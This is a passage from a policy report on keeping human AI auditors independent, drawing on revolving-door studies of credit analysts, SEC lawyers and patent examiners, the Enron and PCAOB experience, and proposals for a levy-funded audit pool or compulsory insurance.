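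The model's most serious omission is that it doesn't distinguish beginners, who need supervision, from veterans. In the first year after doubling its entrants, the profession would have 120 newcomers and only 34 people with five years' experience. Some of those veterans would have to stop auditing to teach, so the profession might do less work for a while even as it grew.

It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to quit. The studies of universities suggest otherwise, since companies prefer young researchers with highly cited work. If the same is true of auditors, a quitting rate of 15 percent could still remove most of the best auditors. The two rates are also linked. Some people may become auditors because they expect the job to lead to a company post, so making it harder to leave could reduce the number who join.

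### Whether companies train future auditors

Researchers who join an AI company may not stay there permanently. Much of the know-how in deep learning is unwritten, as Brookings notes, and people learn it by working with others who have it. A researcher who spends five years at OpenAI will understand how a company builds and tests its models better than most outsiders. If enough people follow Barnes's path from OpenAI to outside evaluation, the companies' hiring may help auditors in the long run.

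The size of the profession depends partly on how many of the auditors who leave later return. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of researchers who left universities for industry stayed there over the next five years, which suggests that up to 30 percent returned. If 30 percent of the auditors who quit eventually returned, the profession in the example would settle at 286 auditors instead of 200, because they would add to the 60 new entrants each year. If only 10 percent returned, it would settle at 222.

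The lower figure may well be closer to the truth. An auditor usually can't offer a returning researcher the secure post and considerable prestige that a university can. Unvested shares also discourage company staff from leaving. Researchers who move to industry publish 65 percent fewer papers a year than those who move between universities, so an auditor may find it harder to judge their recent work.

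Those who do return may not be able to use their knowledge immediately. A company's recent employees know the most about its weaknesses, but cooling-off rules would often keep them from auditing it. They could still audit its competitors, where much of what they know about training and testing models would apply.

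## Rating analysts, regulators and patent examiners: how the prospect of a job affects judgement

A rule that stops auditors from joining the companies they audit is worth its drawbacks only if the hope of such a job changes how they judge. Economists have tested this on credit analysts, government lawyers, bank supervisors and patent examiners, with conflicting results. Some overseers were lenient towards the firms that later hired them, while others did more accurate or more aggressive work than colleagues who stayed in their jobs.

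### Two hypotheses

The usual worry is that an overseer who wants to work at a firm will treat it leniently in the hope of an offer, which economists call "capture" or "rent seeking". The two sides need not strike a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, point out that an official may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favor.

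The rival hypothesis, which economists call the "human capital" or "schooling" hypothesis, is that the prospect of a job makes overseers work harder. Firms want people with proven expertise, so an ambitious overseer has a reason to learn the job thoroughly and to let others see the results.

Suppose a credit analyst rates the debt of ten companies and hopes to join one of them. The two hypotheses predict different behavior before the analyst changes jobs.

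| What to compare | Favoritism | Showing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the future employer | More generous than other analysts' ratings of it | As accurate as the analyst's other ratings |
| Ratings of the other nine companies | Little change | More accurate |
| Years when companies are hiring | More generous to likely employers | More accurate |
| How the ratings look years later | Worse where the analyst was generous | Better in general |

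An analyst can rate nine companies carefully and be too generous to a tenth that might offer them a job. An analyst who doesn't yet know which company will make an offer may be generous to all ten. A study that compared only the eventual employer with the other nine would then find no difference.

Pay in shares could add to the temptation. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) treats the future job as a call option, which gains value when the company does well but leaves its holder no worse off when the company does badly. If the job pays a fraction α of the company's value V, and the official now earns K, the official gains αV − K by moving. If that amount is negative, the official can stay put, and the gain is zero.

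Suppose an official earns $400,000 and could get a job worth 0.001 percent of a company's value, or $500,000 at a company valued at $50 billion. Moving would gain the official $100,000. If a lenient decision raised the company's value by a fifth, the gain would double to $200,000. If the company's value halved instead, the official would stay in government and lose nothing.

Charles-Cadogan illustrates this model with a calibration but does not test it. The model also fits AI companies imperfectly. A company that offers a recruit $1.6 million in shares usually converts that sum into shares at the price on the day of the grant, so the recruit gains nothing from an earlier rise. Most auditors probably care more about whether they get an offer at all.

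### Credit analysts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and their analysts often leave to work for firms they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with benchmark agencies' ratings, before and after the analysts began to favor a firm. If an analyst's rating of a firm rises while the benchmark rating does not, the firm's finances are unlikely to be the reason.

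"Revolving Doors on Wall Street" found that credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for firms they rated had inflated those firms' ratings before switching jobs, but not the ratings of other firms. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the hiring firms' credit quality, judged by market-based measures. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the inflation at roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings and call it modest.

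Stock analysts seem to behave in a similar way. Lourie (2014), in *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, studied analysts who took jobs at companies they covered. In their last year before the move, these analysts changed their forecasts, target prices and recommendations in ways that suggest they were trying to win favor with their future employers. The sample contained 299 analysts, according to the news report *Regulators Fail to Police Conflicts of Interest Among Wall Street Analysts*.

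The best evidence for the skill hypothesis also comes from credit ratings. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securitized products, such as bundles of loans, between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27 percent of the analysts joined prestigious investment banks that underwrote (arranged and sold) securities rated by Moody's.

Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the original analyst could not hide a mistake. She found that, among analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time, those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78 percent (5.5 percentage points) more likely to join one of these banks.

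This could mean only that banks hire talented people. To test whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed when such a job became more likely. She used sudden changes in the demand for bankers and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different securities. Both methods gave a large effect, with a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improving accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. The estimate from colleagues' departures depends on the assumption that these departures affect an analyst's accuracy only through job prospects, which is reasonable but hard to prove.

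Kempf also found some favoritism. Rating a particular bank's deals generously made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though generous ratings did not improve an analyst's chances with banks in general. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector* adds that analysts' performance on their future employers' securities began to worsen during their last year at Moody's.

Kempf's results are compatible with those of Cornaggia and colleagues, because the prospect of a bank job can make an analyst better at most ratings and worse at the few that concern that bank. Only 13 percent of Kempf's sample, about 32 people, joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated, so favoritism toward future employers hardly affected average accuracy.

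Analysts who plan to stay at a rating agency may still face pressure from their employer. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An organisation that evaluates AI models and depends on companies for access to them could have a similar reason to prefer less critical staff.

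### Lawyers and bank supervisors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules of American financial markets, and many of its lawyers later join firms that defend clients against it. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, they found support for the skill hypothesis, which holds that lawyers enforce the rules more aggressively to show future employers their expertise. They also found some signs that lawyers went easier on defendants to win favor with those employers.

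Lawyers who later joined such defense firms tended to be more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department or naming chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which reported on an early version of the study. This makes sense because a defense firm wants lawyers who know how to win such cases. The firm also earns fees from tough prosecutions, at the defendant's expense.

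The sample includes only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator who had studied the SEC's former employees, said in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt That Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that he had found contacts between current and former staff long before that stage. An investigation that an official quietly drops would not appear in the data. Similarly, an AI auditor can do a company a favor by choosing not to run a test.

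Individual SEC lawyers also have limited freedom to help a future employer. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the SEC's daily work as highly collaborative, with several levels of review, and think this greatly reduces the scope for staff to seek private gain. They worry more about the leaders who set the agency's agenda.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied the movement of staff between banks and their supervisors. Tabakovic and Wollmann list this study among those that compared states or periods and generally found no evidence of capture. Such comparisons can show whether supervision weakens overall, but they can easily miss a supervisor who is lenient with only one of ten banks.

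Movement from industry into regulation may have different effects. Charles-Cadogan summarizes work by Colonnello and colleagues on European bank supervisors whose boards included former financial executives. Banks under such boards held less regulatory capital (the cushion that protects them against losses) and grew faster. This association might have other causes, but it suggests that rules about future jobs address only part of the problem.

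### How one study separated favoritism from selection

Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves legal protection. Many leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications for inventors, including firms whose applications they have examined. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers.

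A simple comparison would not prove much. An examiner might grant more patents to a law firm because it files good applications, and later join it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann express the problem as an equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection the examiner gives a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. Together, η and ε are the protection the examiner believes the firm deserves. Favoritism means θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η may rise with x, because people like to work for firms they respect.

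The patent office partly removes this difficulty by assigning applications almost at random within narrow technical fields, so examiners can't make themselves look generous by picking a favorite firm's easiest cases.

Next, the researchers accounted for how often each examiner grants patents and how often each firm's applications succeed. Suppose the average grant rate is 63 percent, an examiner grants 3 percentage points more than average, and a firm does 2 points better than average with other examiners. One would expect this examiner to grant 68 percent of the firm's applications. If the actual figure is 77 percent, neither the examiner's generosity nor the firm's success with other examiners explains the extra 9 points.

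Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. But an examiner might have had good reasons to admire the firm, so the researchers also looked for leniency toward firms that could have hired the examiner but did not.

The researchers assumed that an examiner who took a job in one neighborhood had probably considered other firms nearby. Examiners' grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, even after controlling for the examiner and the city. This increase was more than half as large as the one for the firm that hired them.

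Patent examiners were also more lenient toward future employers when private job growth was strong. The difference in grant rates favoring these firms averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. If this difference reflected respect for the firms' work, it should not depend so much on the state of the economy.

Another test looked at where examiners had gone to college. People often want to work near where they studied, and examiners who left for law firms tended to join firms near their old colleges. These examiners had also granted more patents to firms near those colleges, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Patent decisions could not have affected where an examiner had already studied, so this is good evidence that the desire for a job came before the extra grants.

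The researchers also measured the patents' quality by how often later patents cited them. Patents that examiners granted to future employers were cited 21 to 27 percent less often than others, though they should have been at least as valuable if the examiners had merely recognized good applications. The examiners had also demanded fewer limits on what these patents covered.

No single test is conclusive. For example, firms in the same neighborhood may specialize in similar inventions, and citations are a rough measure of quality. But favoritism explains all the results, which would otherwise require several separate coincidences.

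Examiners who later left for law firms did better work in other respects. The other patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those their colleagues granted. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore do not conclude that the government should restrict examiners' next jobs. They say restrictions could discourage talented recruits and give examiners less reason to work hard.

### Officials who have not yet left

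Most of these studies examine the earlier decisions of people who moved. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, objected that lenient behavior might attract job offers even if the official never sought them, so they looked instead for officials who gave up pay to protect their chances of an outside job.

For most officials, the one-year ban on lobbying their old agency applies only if their salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who hopes to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to keep their salary just below it. Records of 22 million federal employees show an unusual cluster of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of regulators in those agencies responded to this incentive and gave up 7.4 percent of their potential pay.

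The SEC provided a check because its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who then had fewer outside options, increased their enforcement activity compared with other staff. This suggests that the prospect of a job had made them more lenient, the opposite of what deHaan and colleagues mostly found at the same agency.

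Officials in the cluster had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues before they approached the threshold, so the people with the strongest reason to protect an outside career may be among an agency's best performers.

By contrast, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 and found that those who had private-sector jobs both before and after their time in office enforced the rules more strictly than the others. The two studies share an author, Kalmenovitz, and need not contradict each other. An agency head gets public credit for a large fine, while few outsiders notice when a junior official decides not to open a case. Agency heads with business experience may also differ from others in ways that have little to do with their next job.

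A longer restriction might not achieve much. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of staff by 0.13 percent, partly because more officials would keep their salaries below the threshold. They suggest that stronger internal controls may work better.

### Why the results differ

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), by the law professor Asaf Eckstein and two students, argues that limits on officials' next jobs should vary with the agency and the role. Of the 6,430 directors and executives they surveyed at large American companies, 495 had worked in government, most in a different sector from their present company. The survey does not measure leniency, but the studies of decisions support the argument.

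The effect of a prospective job depends largely on whether the future employer is the party being judged. When a credit analyst joins a company they rated, or a patent examiner joins a law firm whose applications they decided, leniency directly helps the new employer. SEC lawyers mostly join firms that represent defendants, and they can show those firms their skill by being tough on a defendant. The analysts Kempf studied were between these cases, because banks wanted accurate analysts in general but also benefited from generous ratings of their own deals.

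Skill must also be visible to employers. Banks could see from Moody's later corrections which analysts had been right, and a lawyer's cases are on public record. A patent's citations take years to accumulate, so a law firm can't wait for them before hiring a young examiner, but it knows immediately whether the examiner granted the firm's applications.

The overseer's discretion also matters, because an overseer who wants to do a favor needs the freedom to do it. Patent examiners decide cases alone. Supervisors must review their work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp. The federal agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the salary clusters also tend to have broad powers and little supervision by elected officials.

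### What this suggests about AI auditors

None of these studies covers AI evaluators, so applying their findings to AI auditing is an inference. The known moves from METR and government offices to AI companies do not show how those people judged the companies beforehand.

AI auditors judge companies that might hire them, which is also the most worrying feature of the patent and credit cases. There are also very few such companies. METR has assessed internal models from four of them, so some of its researchers may already have judged most of their likely future employers. Patent examiners were lenient toward possible employers as well as actual ones. If these researchers were too, their leniency could extend to nearly the whole industry.

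The companies are also rivals, which may limit this effect. An auditor who finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model might impress Anthropic. Safety teams at AI companies do much the same work as auditors, so they may prefer to hire someone who finds real problems. This is the best reason to expect the prospect of a company job to improve some auditors' work, as it did for Kempf's analysts.

The pay gap between auditing AI companies and working for them is at least as large as the gap between examining patents and practising patent law. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn $160,000. In the invented example of two job offers, the gap was similar in proportion but came to $350,000 a year. For government testers, the proportional gap is often larger. AI companies are also hiring heavily, and patent examiners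 were most lenient when jobs were plentiful.

Some of an AI auditor's judgements are easier for outsiders to check than others. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack and a user soon makes it do so, the mistake is obvious. But if an auditor wrongly accepts a company's safeguards against a rare catastrophe, no later correction or citation count will reveal the error unless the catastrophe happens.

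An AI company can judge an auditor's skill better than the public can, because it knows which problems its own staff missed. An auditor who wants a job there has a reason to search hard for flaws but describe them mildly in the published report. Because this would bias the report's wording, anyone reviewing the audit would need to see the test results as well as the conclusions.

AI auditors have wide discretion because there are no settled standards for what counts as a safe model. However, they usually work in teams, as SEC lawyers do, and a colleague can challenge an overly lenient conclusion. This protection is weaker if everyone on the team hopes to work for the same few companies, and may be weaker still when evaluators work inside the company and see its staff every day.

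Many evaluators also chose the work because they fear what AI could do, and some gave up much higher pay for it. Credit analysts and patent examiners had no obvious equivalent motive. Evaluators' concern about AI probably makes deliberate favors rarer, but those who believe they can reduce the danger from inside a company may want to work there for public-spirited reasons.

Job prospects would most likely affect AI auditors much as Kempf found they affected rating analysts, encouraging good work in general but also some leniency toward a particular employer shortly before a move. That mixture did little harm to average accuracy at Moody's, where analysts issued thousands of ratings. It could do more harm in AI auditing, where one team's report may be the only outside check on a model before its release.

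Kempf prefers a narrow rule that bars analysts from joining firms they have recently rated, because a broad ban would weaken their incentive to do good work. But the two rules differ much less in AI, because an auditor who has recently assessed four of the leading companies would have few left to join.

This bias would be hard to measure directly in AI auditing because auditors make so few comparable decisions. Suppose they approved 63 percent of the claims they assessed, like patent examiners, and were 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve a future employer's claims. A simple study would need about 475 decisions about future employers, and as many about other companies, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In a field with a few dozen auditors, a bias as large as the patent office's could persist for years before anyone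 was able to show it statistically.

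## Financial auditing after Enron: waiting periods and a fee-funded overseer

Companies pay the financial auditors who check their accounts, and often recruit them as employees. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, the US Congress limited these ties and created a body to inspect auditors' work. Compulsory fees fund that body, and for years its chair earned more than three times the ceiling on ordinary federal salaries. Some proposals for auditing AI companies follow the same pattern.

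### How Arthur Andersen was tied to Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron for about 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services to management.

A large audit fee proves little by itself, because a company with more sites or more complicated transactions may need more auditing. Lawrence Revsine, an accounting professor at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that nobody could yet infer wrongdoing from an audit costing $25 million rather than $15 million.

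Andersen's own records show that in February 2001 its partners discussed a conflict of interest at Enron. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that it could manage the risks and kept the client.

A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would not have prevented this. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, far below the 10 or 15 percent that other professions treat as a threat to independence. But Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office and for the partner who ran the audit. An AI auditor could likewise have many clients and still employ someone whose career depends on one of them.

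People also moved between the two firms. Richard Causey worked on Enron's audit at Andersen, then joined Enron and became its chief accounting officer. He later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Andersen's auditors had offices in Enron's headquarters and worked with former colleagues whom Enron had hired. When Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen removed him from Enron work.

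However, Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who warned that the company's accounts might be false, had also come from Andersen. She told Andersen of her concerns in August 2001. A former auditor inside a company may know how to mislead its current auditors but may also recognize bad accounting that other employees miss.

Representative Jim Greenwood told a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that more than 4,000 Enron employees had lost their jobs and that $70 billion in wealth had vanished. Andersen collapsed too. In June 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice after its employees shredded Enron documents, and by the end of August its American workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

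Andersen kept Enron as a client even though it had a strong reputation to lose. Enron paid fees every year, and the partners who benefited from them must have thought a scandal was unlikely. Andersen's decision weakens an argument often made by people who favor private auditing, that an auditor will protect its reputation because nobody will hire an auditor they don't trust.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

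Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued detailed rules under the act, which it explained in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*.

| Tie between auditor and client | What the rules forbid | What they still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A firm may not audit a company if someone from its audit team took a key financial reporting post there without a one-year wait | The person can start at once if the company changes its auditor, or can take another kind of job |
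| Familiarity | The lead partner and the reviewing partner may not stay on an audit for more than five years in a row | The same firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| Consulting | An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit | The auditor can sell tax advice and some other services if the client's audit committee approves |
| Partners' pay | An audit partner may not earn pay for selling a client services other than auditing | The firm as a whole can profit from those services |

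The cooling-off rule puts more pressure on the company and its audit firm than on the person who moves. If a company immediately hires a finance chief from the team that audits it, it must find another audit firm. That is expensive and disruptive, so the company will usually wait or choose someone else. The auditor can keep their job in the meantime, which is easier on them than a rule that makes people spend a year out of work between jobs.

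The SEC's final rules covered fewer people than its original proposal. The agency said one benefit of the narrower scope was to ease concerns about how the rules would affect foreign accounting firms.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but the law moved the choice from executives to an audit committee of directors independent of management. A finance chief can no longer easily dismiss a strict auditor, though the auditor can still lose the contract.

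### When a former auditor runs the client's accounts

*Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) compared American companies with and without a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before the cash changes hands. Managers estimate many of them, so abnormally large accruals can mean that managers are making the company's results look better than they are. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts.

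*The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) was more reassuring. It found little sign that companies that had hired a financial executive directly from their auditor manipulated their earnings more than others. The two papers cover different people, and a former partner on the board may have much more influence over an audit team than a newly hired manager does.

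Neither comparison can prove what effect a former auditor had. A company with complicated accounts has good reason to hire a former auditor, and those accounts may produce large accruals whether or not it does. If the former auditor did make a difference, it may be because the audit team deferred to an old boss, or because the new executive knew which items the team would check. The auditor may also have gone easy on the company before leaving the audit firm, as credit analysts did with their future employers.

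A one-year wait gives an audit team time to change its members and methods, so it should reduce the team's deference to a former colleague and make that person's inside knowledge less useful. It does much less to prevent leniency before the move, because an ambitious auditor may still want a job that is a year away, even if the delay makes it somewhat less attractive.

The waiting period's effect is very hard to measure. The rule began at about the same time as the limits on consulting, the first inspections of audit firms and a requirement that chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Any of these could explain an improvement in audits after 2003. The rule also applied to all listed companies, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with.

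### An overseer outside the civil service

American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, and the SEC appoints its five board members to staggered five-year terms, according to the PCAOB's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). It sets standards for the firms that audit companies, inspects their work and punishes serious failures.

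PCAOB board member Kara Stein said at a December 2025 board meeting that the organization had over 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 audit firms a year and commonly review more than 900 audits. That is a much larger staff than any AI evaluator has, and these inspectors only check audits done by other people.

Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory "accounting support fee", which the SEC set at $306 million for 2026. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) puts the listed companies' share at $280.3 million. Because the fee is compulsory, a company that dislikes the PCAOB's findings can't respond by withholding the money.

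The PCAOB also sets its own pay. Sarbanes-Oxley requires its salaries to be "comparable to private sector" salaries for similar work, such as accounting and supervision. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that from 2009 to 2025 the chair earned $672,676 a year and the other board members $546,891. The 2026 budget allows $272.9 million for personnel, or roughly $330,000 for each of an expected 817 staff. This is an average cost to the employer, not a salary, but it suggests that ordinary staff are also well paid. By comparison, the top salary at the American government's AI testing center is $197,200.

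The high pay seems to have helped the PCAOB keep people. Daniel Goelzer, a founding board member, said that few senior staff had traditionally chosen to leave (Ho 2026, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). The chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, was due to leave in July 2026 after 17 years (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*). By contrast, many technical posts at Britain's AI Security Institute last about two years.

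Goelzer offers an informed opinion but no turnover figures. He also sees a drawback in long careers, since they leave fewer openings for people with current expertise. This would matter more in AI, where methods change much faster than in accounting. The PCAOB's competitors also make offers that are easier to match than those of AI companies. Accounting firms pay their partners very well, but they rarely offer recruits shares that might triple in value within two years.

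Good pay has not kept the PCAOB free of conflicts. In 2018 the SEC accused former PCAOB staff of helping the accounting firm KPMG find out in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. One had taken confidential lists when he left for KPMG. The SEC alleged that another passed on information while he still worked at the PCAOB and was looking for a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and cheating on its training exams.

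### How the PCAOB lost its high salaries

As an SEC commissioner in 2007, Paul Atkins voted against the PCAOB's budget because he thought its board members earned too much. He returned to the SEC as chair in 2025. That July, PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned at his request, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, and Atkins announced that he expected the SEC to examine the board's pay.

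CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reported that the board had proposed cutting its own salaries by 20 percent. In December the board voted unanimously to cut the chair's salary by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, which should leave the chair with about $323,000 and the others with about $317,000 each. Some of the highest-paid staff also took pay cuts. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* adds that outside consultants will review how the organization pays everyone else.

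Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax", which is a reasonable argument for having someone restrain the PCAOB's spending, since companies can't refuse to pay. An outgoing board member pointed out that the PCAOB had underspent its budget by an average of over 7 percent a year since 2018. But Stein worried that the PCAOB might struggle to keep talented staff and attract good leaders, and warned that the damage might not be clear for several years.

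Goelzer traces the dispute to a Supreme Court ruling that the SEC could remove board members at will. Replacing the board then became customary when political control of the SEC changed, which made the job more like a political appointment and an expert's salary harder to justify. He expects lower pay to increase turnover among senior staff in the long run.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. People who have already made their money can afford a pay cut, just as some wealthy employees of AI companies can afford to join METR. But an overseer that relies on such people will often have leaders who spent their careers at the firms it inspects.

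The PCAOB's independence has other limits. The SEC expects the board to meet with SEC staff every quarter about policy and the budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The budget is subject to automatic federal spending cuts, even though it is funded by fees. PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Audit Board's 2026 Budget and Fees* puts the 2026 cut at 5.7 percent, or $20.6 million. The board also survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

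The cuts are continuing. The PCAOB's $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, is 12 percent below its 2025 budget (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Compulsory fees and a legal promise of competitive pay protected the PCAOB's top salaries for 16 years, but could not protect them permanently because political appointees choose its board and approve its spending.

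### A fund that hires AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Like the PCAOB, it could catch careless audits but would not change who pays for them, so they also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which AI companies would pay for audits but could not choose their auditors. They point to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

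Under their plan, a law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance, and a publicly accountable body would approve the fees. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and hire the auditors. Neither the companies nor the auditors would have any role in governing the administrator.

Auditors would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they intended to run. A committee whose members served fixed terms would reject bidders without the necessary skills, staff or security before comparing prices. If several auditors qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

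The administrator would pay the auditor in stages, such as when it finished collecting data, when it handed over the evidence and when it submitted the report. Payment would not depend on the audit's conclusion, and auditors would get no bonus for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and another part for training, shared methods and new auditors.

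Drug regulation is a closer precedent than the PCAOB in one respect. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund government reviews of their products, and they can't choose a more sympathetic reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues also describe the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, which Meta funds through a trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to add more, and a voluntary fund for AI audits would depend on its contributors in the same way.

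### What a levy would cost

If the fund employed 1,000 auditors at a cost of $600,000 each, including benefits and offices, it would need $600 million a year. Press reports based on unnamed sources put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion in mid-to-late 2026, so the levy would be about 0.4 percent of their revenue.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The third row uses the PCAOB's average personnel cost. The last row uses the hypothetical AI company offer from the comparison with METR's pay, after the shares it includes have tripled in value.

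| Auditors | Cost of each | Total per year | Share of $135 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $600,000 | $60 million | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | $600,000 | $600 million | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | $330,000 | $330 million | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | $1,550,000 | $1.55 billion | 1.1% |

An industry-wide fund could match the AI company's offer for 1,000 people and still take little more than 1 percent of two companies' revenue.

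The revenue figures are unaudited and annualized, meaning that a recent period's sales are scaled up to a full year. If actual revenue were half as high, a $600 million levy would take 0.9 percent of it. A company that spends more than it earns would also have to pay the levy from investors' money. But Google, Meta and others would presumably contribute too, which would lower the rate for everyone.

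Each company's share would be harder to agree on. The PCAOB divides its fee among listed companies by their market value. A charge on total revenue would fall heavily on Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and if the charge were on AI revenue, companies could dispute what counts. Kalkar and colleagues suggest basing fees on the expected work, using factors such as how many model families a company has and how complex they are to assess. This seems fairer, though a company might then try to present a new model as a minor update.

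### What a fund would leave unsolved

If auditors were paid from a compulsory fund, they would not have to fear losing their next contract with the company over a harsh report. They would also not have to rely on donors, and the prospect of steady work might persuade more people to train as auditors.

The fund would not quickly produce 1,000 qualified people. That is nearly 30 times METR's staff in August 2026, and more than twice the 373 safety employees that Glass.ai counted at four AI companies. If the fund offered very high pay immediately, it would probably hire many of its first auditors from METR, Apollo Research and government offices. AI companies could respond by raising their own offers, and then the levy would increase salaries more than it increased the number of auditors. A fund that started with 100 auditors and spent heavily on training would be more realistic.

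The fund would not stop auditors from hoping for a job at an AI company either. It could narrow the pay gap, which should weaken the temptation, but some people would still want to help build the models. The leaks to KPMG happened at an overseer with guaranteed fees and good salaries. The fund would also need a separate legal right to see the companies' models and records.

The fund could also create a new kind of dependence. An auditor that offends one AI company today can still work for the others, but one that offends the fund's administrator could lose all its work. If a government wanted milder reports, it could cut the fund's budget or replace the people who assign the audits. Kalkar and colleagues recognize part of this danger and suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that oversees auditors from political shifts and government salary caps. The PCAOB has never had to follow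 the civil service pay scale, but the SEC still brought about the cuts.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to letting AI companies select and pay their auditors, but would rely on insurers instead of a fund. The law would require AI companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's dangers would lose money on claims, so it would have a reason to hire strict auditors and charge careless companies more.

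An insurer that commissions an audit has a financial interest in an accurate answer, which an AI company or a fund administrator may not have. If its auditors missed something serious, the insurer would suffer financially in a way that Andersen's partners did not expect to. This arrangement could also work without a large public body.

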